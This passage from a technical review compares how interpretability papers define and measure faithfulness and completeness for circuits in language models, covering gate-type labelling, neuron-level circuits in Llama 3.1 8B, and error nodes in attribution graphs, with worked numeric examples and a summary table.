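| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | yes | yes |

Noising misses OR gates because when it corrupts one input, the other keeps the output unchanged. A method that leaves each unimportant connection corrupted when it tests the next will discard the first input it tests and keep the second, so the result depends on the search order. Chen and colleagues therefore run both a noising and a denoising search. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do.

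They also work out the smallest circuits that pass each test when a gate feeds the output directly. Faithfulness requires every input of AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. Completeness, measured by removing the whole circuit, requires every input of OR and ADDER gates but only one input of each AND gate. A circuit can therefore pass the removal test with only one input of an AND gate, even though that input does nothing by itself.

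Their experiments used GPT-2 small, three search methods, three tasks, and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a circuit found by both searches damaged the model more than removing one of the same size found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less across 30 runs with different random seeds, measured by the number of connections on which pairs of circuits differed. For circuits of 5,000 connections on the task with Mary and John, this number was higher with noising alone by about 510 for EdgePruning and 127 for ACDC. It was only about 15 higher for EAP, which tests each connection with all the others intact and so misses both inputs of an OR gate every time.

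The gates found in GPT-2 small fit what researchers already knew about its attention heads. OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function, as one would expect if the heads back each other up, while AND gates combined heads with different functions.

The labels depend on the two searches returning circuits of similar size. If noising returns many more connections than denoising, some ADDER connections will appear only in noising's list and get the label AND. Both searches fail on the model with P, Q and R, where any two are enough to switch the output on, because corrupting one input leaves two running and restoring one is not enough. With ACDC, both searches discard whichever component they test first and keep the other two. Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical, since their circuits were no more faithful overall than those from noising alone.

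### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, look for circuits made of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger language model. They express faithfulness and completeness as fractions. Let m be the average difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect forms of a verb. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)) and

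completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(∅) is the result when every neuron under study is fixed at its average activity. For example, suppose m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with every neuron fixed, 4.6 for the circuit alone and 1.4 for the model without the circuit. Faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1.

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score means a more complete circuit. In the example with two redundant components, {P} scores 1 on both measures, while {P, Q} scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

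They tested four types of sentence in which a verb has to agree with its subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". For each type, they scored every neuron on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Earlier work had mostly used the outputs of whole layers or trained a second network to extract features, because researchers believed circuits of neurons would be too large. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the layers' outputs.

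The small size also depended on RelP, a method for scoring neurons. Like Golden's method, RelP freezes the nonlinear parts of the model, and like LibraGrad, it halves the derivatives at products. Arora and colleagues also call RelP complete, but in the additive sense, so they use "complete" with two meanings in the same paper.

The circuits contain no attention heads, so the result doesn't mean that 200 neurons can do the task by themselves. Wang and colleagues' circuit has a similar limit, because it contains only attention heads and leaves the other layers running. In both cases, completeness applies only to the kind of component that the researchers removed. A completeness near 0 is also measured by removing the whole circuit at once, so it doesn't rule out omissions like P in the example with three components.

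To find out what the neurons do, which neither score measures, Arora and colleagues traced how a version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They selected 23 of the 257 neurons in the circuit, sorted them into six groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and changed each group's activity. The model's top answer changed for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

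### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

In the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain a language model's answer to one prompt with an attribution graph. They first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, which process each word separately. The substitute's units, called features, are easier to interpret than neurons. The graph shows how the words of the prompt influence the features, and how the features influence one another and the answer.

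The substitute is imperfect, so the graph also contains error nodes, which hold the difference between what the real layers produced and what the features produced. Error nodes affect other nodes, but nothing in the graph explains where their values come from. The graph reproduces the model's output exactly when it includes these nodes and attention and normalisation are frozen. As with implicit biases, this is true by construction, so it isn't a measure of the graph's quality.

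Instead, Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the influence comes from error nodes. They take the absolute value of each connection and scale the connections into each node so they add up to 1. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes their two scores. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the nodes according to their influence on the answer. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the answer without starting at an error node.

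Suppose the answer gets 0.9 of its input from a feature and 0.1 from an error node, and the feature gets 0.6 from a word in the prompt and 0.4 from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54. The completeness score gives the answer a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.9, so it is (1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.6)/1.9, or about 0.76. Completeness is higher because it counts the explained part of each step, even if other steps on the path aren't explained.

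For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' preferred substitute scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, while a simpler one scored 0.78 and 0.37. The full graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues delete the less influential nodes and count them as errors. For another prompt, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for one with 55, and 0.58 for one with 27. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) scores such reduced graphs more strictly, counting only features in a labelled group as explained.

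A graph can score highly and still omit the main step, because the score doesn't count frozen attention as an error. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation made many of their graphs essentially useless.

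Scores from different prompts are also hard to compare. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, both scores rose with conversation length, for unknown reasons.

### What each kind of completeness recovers

The table sets these definitions beside the original one for saliency maps.

| Source | What one uses to recover it | What has to be recovered | Best score |
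|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and Fleuret | a fixed decoder, the map and the input | the output, for every network and input | yes or no |
| Yeh and colleagues | a trained decoder and the upper layers | the network's accuracy on a dataset | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | the circuit, with parts removed | the model's average performance after the same removals | 0 |
| Yu and colleagues | the model without the circuit | nothing better than guessing | chance |
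| Arora and colleagues | the model without the circuit | the average with every neuron fixed | 0 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | the graph, including error nodes | one output, which is automatic, so the score measures the share not due to errors | 1 |

An attribution graph matches one output exactly but only roughly predicts the effects of removing features. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts, the rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the actual effect on other features was 0.72. Wang and colleagues' condition covers removals directly, but it compares only average scores. If a model scores 3 on each of two sentences and a circuit scores 6 on one and 0 on the other, both average 3, so the circuit counts as perfectly faithful despite being wrong on both sentences.
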